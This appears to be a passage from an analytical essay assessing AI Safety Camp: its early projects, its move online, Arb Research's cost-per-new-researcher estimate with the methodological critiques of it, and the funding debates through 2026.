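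The gridworld project closely followed the proposal's advice about choosing topics, and the team had something to show within two months of the camp. The Safe AF project, the only other Gran Canaria project with known results, was a worse fit. It was theoretical and addressed a kind of problem that reinforcement learning researchers had hardly studied, and definitions and proofs are harder to divide among four people than experiments. The team did have the expertise the organisers wanted, since Oesterheld was publishing on closely related questions in 2018 and 2019. Judged by the camp's public results in October 2018, the gridworld project would probably have seemed its main success, while the Safe AF team had not yet finished its paper.

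## Did the camp and its successors produce new AI safety researchers?

The organisers also wanted to bring people into the field, and aimed for three participants to have funding or a research role within a year. In June 2018, Ellen and Linsefors wrote that the camp had met this target less than a month after it ended. They also reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and that eight others felt more motivated or confident about doing research.

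The organisers do not name the three people. The only funding they report is Paul Christiano's support for the bounded rationality team. A team of three would be enough to meet the target, so their claim seems to rest on that grant, but they don't give its size or duration. Christiano knew the field well, so his support was a good sign for the project, but funding to continue one project does not show that the team members went on to research careers.

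It is also hard to tell how much the camp changed what participants would have done without it. Ellen and Linsefors say that many participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came. Such people might have found funding anyway, perhaps a little later. But this makes the two changed career plans more impressive, since the camp could only redirect people who were still undecided. If ten of the 21 were undecided, it redirected a fifth of them. The reports of greater motivation are weaker evidence, because people gave them within weeks of an enjoyable stay on an island and the retrospective came too early for any follow-up.

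Gavin Leech, from the Gridworld team, has the best-documented later career. In Arb Research's survey for an evaluation published in January 2024, Leech was one of the respondents who called AI Safety Camp pivotal to their move into AI safety. By then Leech was doing a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol and had co-founded Arb Research, so the example comes from the evaluators' own firm.

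### The move online

The retrospective announced two more camps, one in Prague and one planned for around March 2019 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which gave researchers free accommodation. The Prague camp went ahead, but the third camp took place in Spain that April instead of in Blackpool. The fourth, fifth and sixth camps were all online. Meeting online removed the need for a venue, meals and flights, which had accounted for nearly all of the first camp's spending, and allowed the programme to grow. The number of participants, excluding project leaders, rose from 32 at the fourth camp to 130 at the ninth.

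The organisers also changed who chose the projects. In 2018, newcomers formed teams around the most popular topics and then looked for advisers. In later camps, a prospective research lead wrote a project plan and other people applied to join it. According to the camp's invitation to project leads, they had to work on their projects for at least ten hours a week and could borrow someone else's idea if they understood it and gave credit.

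Linsefors has argued that planning and leading a project is much easier than being a general mentor, so the camp could recruit leads whom more prestigious programmes would never approach. Having leads run the projects addressed some of the complaints from Prague about vague topics and unclear leadership. It also avoided the shortage of senior researchers that had frustrated the first organisers. But a lead fairly new to the field could still pick a poor question, and a team could spend three months on it.

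### Arb Research's estimate

By January 2024 the programme had run out of money, and the organisers were running the ninth camp, with 130 participants in 26 projects, without pay. AI Safety Camp warned in a public appeal that this was probably the end of the programme, because it is hard to restart one after its organisers have moved on. The appeal also cited a preliminary result from the evaluation the organisers had commissioned, which found that the camp produced new AI safety researchers at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 each.

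Arb Research wanted to count AI safety researchers who would not have entered the field without the camp. It looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before their camp but at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of all 101 participants, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and so had plausibly changed direction.

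The survey covered every camp and drew 24 responses, from about a tenth of all participants. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in their starting alignment research, though the evaluation gives this number as five elsewhere. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17%, but people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, preferred the figure from the publication records and estimated a rate of 5–10% for future camps, with 70% confidence.

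The cost per new researcher is the yearly budget divided by the number of participants who become researchers. The evaluators assumed 100 participants a year and took the budget from the organisers' proposals, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000:

| Share who become researchers | Budget of $60,000 | Budget of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (five people) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% (ten people) | $6,000 | $30,000 |

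The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the best and worst cases because it pairs the cheap camp with the low rate and the expensive camp with the high one. That pairing makes sense if extra money helps more participants become researchers, but the evaluation contains no evidence on whether it does. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is therefore a fairer summary of the calculation.

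Even the full range is probably too narrow. With eight cases among 101 people, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 4% to 15%. At the 70% confidence that Holton chose, chance alone accounts for roughly the whole 5–10% range, so the range makes no allowance for uncertainty about whether the camp caused the eight changes. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

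Arb Research compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals working on AI safety. A grant for building skills averaged $53,000 a year. The evaluators concluded that the camp cost about the same or less per new researcher, even if every such grant produced a researcher the field would otherwise have lost. But the grants cover living costs, while the cheapest version of the camp pays participants nothing. A hundred people working ten hours a week for three months put in about 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each new researcher at the estimated rates. Many of them presumably enjoyed the work and learned from it, but the comparison should still count their time.

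### How far to trust the estimate

Readers of the appeal objected that the organisers had paid for the evaluation. One argued that people rarely criticise whoever is paying them strongly in public, even when no further work is likely, because they feel indebted. Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked for an honest assessment, partly to test their own beliefs, and would not have wanted bad news hidden. Ellen accepted more of the criticism and advised readers to treat the evaluation with some scepticism.

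Arb's directors also had personal ties to the programme. According to Ellen, Leech deliberately stood back and appointed Holton, who had no connection with the camp. However, Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early editions. Holton had expected to find almost nobody who owed their place in the field to the camp, and reported being surprised by how many did. This is mildly reassuring about the evaluator's motives, but the method has problems that are unrelated to the evaluator's honesty.

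The main limitation of the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, as Arb Research acknowledged, and some would have gone on to publish without attending. Following up with rejected applicants would give some idea of how many. That would hardly work for the first camp, which turned away only seven people, but later camps could try it.

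Some of the evaluators' choices lowered the estimate. Removing everyone with a background in AI excluded machine learning researchers whom the camp might have persuaded to switch to safety. Publication records also miss people who went into policy, engineering or running organisations. The evaluators gave the camp no credit for helping established researchers or for getting committed newcomers started sooner. Staff at MATS, commenting on the evaluation, said that their programme aimed more to speed people up than to convert them, since becoming a researcher takes years and many drop out. The two programmes also share some successes. An analysis of fellows' careers found nine people who had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and it is hard to say how much credit each programme should get.

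A single rate also probably can't describe camps that differed so much. One commenter argued that meeting in person encourages people more than working online, and recalled that the 2018 camp had admitted about 80% of applicants (the actual figure was 25 of 32, or 78%). If the commenter was right about encouragement, figures from the online camps may understate how much the ten days in Gran Canaria helped participants. But many of those participants were already committed, which left fewer to convert. The evaluation therefore provides very little evidence about the first camp in particular.

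The evaluators also didn't try to measure the quality of anyone's research, which they thought too difficult in a field where people disagree about which work helps. But a few researchers may account for most of a programme's value, in which case the average cost per researcher matters much less than who the researchers are. Arb Research named Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight people it had identified, and Alex Mallen, at EleutherAI, as probably the most impactful. Among survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, it singled out Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo Research. If the camp brought even a few such people into the field, it was probably worth its small budget.

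### The dispute over funding

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued against the programme in a comment on the January 2024 appeal. Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason. Former participants had praised the camp, but Kwa saw no particular reason to believe it was currently good. Kwa also thought it was unlikely to attract the best talent, because MATS had become better and more prestigious and people could now go straight into residencies at AI companies.

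Linsefors answered that the camp was not trying to compete for the same people. MATS looks for the strongest applicants and pairs them with well-known mentors, but after it fills its places, hundreds of people worth helping remain, as do dozens who could lead them. The camp's part-time, online format also suits people who cannot leave a job for several months. A participant from the 2021–22 camp agreed that MATS had helped more, but guessed that AI Safety Camp was about 50 times cheaper.

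Kwa also pointed out that only two of the papers the organisers listed were published after 2021. One was in a minor journal and the other at a conference workshop, which seemed a poor result for a programme that had recently had 52 participants at a single camp. Another commenter replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had not fallen much. It was also rather early to judge the 2023 camp, which had ended less than a year before.

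Ellen said the camp did not aim at prestigious conferences, and both organisers thought what participants did afterwards mattered more. Kwa had suggested measuring much the same thing by adding up the value of the research that recent participants went on to produce, but did not have time to do this.

Another concern was Ellen's judgement. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and had shared posts arguing this, which Kwa and others considered badly reasoned. Linsefors explained that the two organisers chose projects separately. Ellen chose only those aimed at stopping or restricting AI development, while Linsefors, who thought alignment was probably possible, chose most of the others. The replies largely persuaded one reader who had at first found Kwa's criticisms helpful.

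A grantmaker who had assessed the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund raised a more serious problem. The grantmaker still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the new leads seemed markedly weaker and almost none of the research directions looked exciting. The grantmaker considered funding only the promising teams, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant. On this view, the record of the earlier camps was a poor guide to the later ones, and the evaluation relied on it too heavily.

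Linsefors defended a policy of trying everything, provided a project had a reasonable plan, an account of how it might reduce AI risk, and no large downside. Linsefors thought participants were adults who could judge for themselves, and that the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. The disagreement is about whether experienced people can tell in advance which directions are worthwhile. If they can, the camp was wasting some of its participants' time. Even if they can't, beginners may learn more from a lead who has already made the common mistakes. One participant had told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

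The strongest testimony for the camp came from the donor who had given €5,000, a former participant who worked at Apollo Research. The donor thought there was a good chance they would never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp, and believed that four of the six people on their team had attended one of the camps. After a brief look at the ninth camp's projects, the donor found them no worse on average than those from their own year, when established mentors had proposed the topics.

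### The programme after 2024

The appeal had asked for at least $28,000 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. A basic online camp would cost about $58,000, of which $56,000 would pay two organisers for four months. AI Safety Camp later reported on the appeal's page that it had found enough money from donors to cover the organisers' back pay and their salaries for a tenth edition. That edition ran from January to April 2025 and offered stipends only to participants from low-income countries. AI Safety Camp (2025) listed published papers, grants for further research and some moves into full-time AI safety work among its outputs, but did not estimate how many people would have made those moves anyway.

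The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* reports 27 projects, with members working ten hours a week and joining weekly meetings, much as the first organisers had proposed. AI Safety Camp's announced projects went well beyond technical research, so counting new researchers would miss much of what the programme is trying to do. One team would simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, another would study when tools for monitoring AI models fail, and others would make short videos or organise protests.

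Linsefors planned to take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser, according to the AI Safety Camp funding case for that edition. A coordinator named Robert would run the conceptual and technical projects. That Linsefors oversaw most of the projects is therefore no longer a sufficient reply to Kwa, and the quality of the technical projects depends heavily on Robert.

The camp was still short of money. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen sought $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000, and the page showed no pledges in late January 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations until the end of March. Ellen also promised to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which would partly address the grantmaker's objection. Erik Leklem, who took part in the eleventh camp, commented under a later copy of the appeal that the camp was a big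 part of the push to leave a US government career for full-time work on AI safety.

The programme continued. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated on 4 November, listed a new round of team applications from 13 to 29 November, presumably for the twelfth camp. This does not show that the appeal succeeded, because the organisers had run a camp without pay before.

By then newcomers could apply to many more programmes than in 2018, but they faced more competition. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of around 3–10% at selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% at part-time remote ones. Losing AI Safety Camp would probably make little difference to someone who could get into several of these. The camp matters more to people the other programmes would reject, whose later careers are also less certain.
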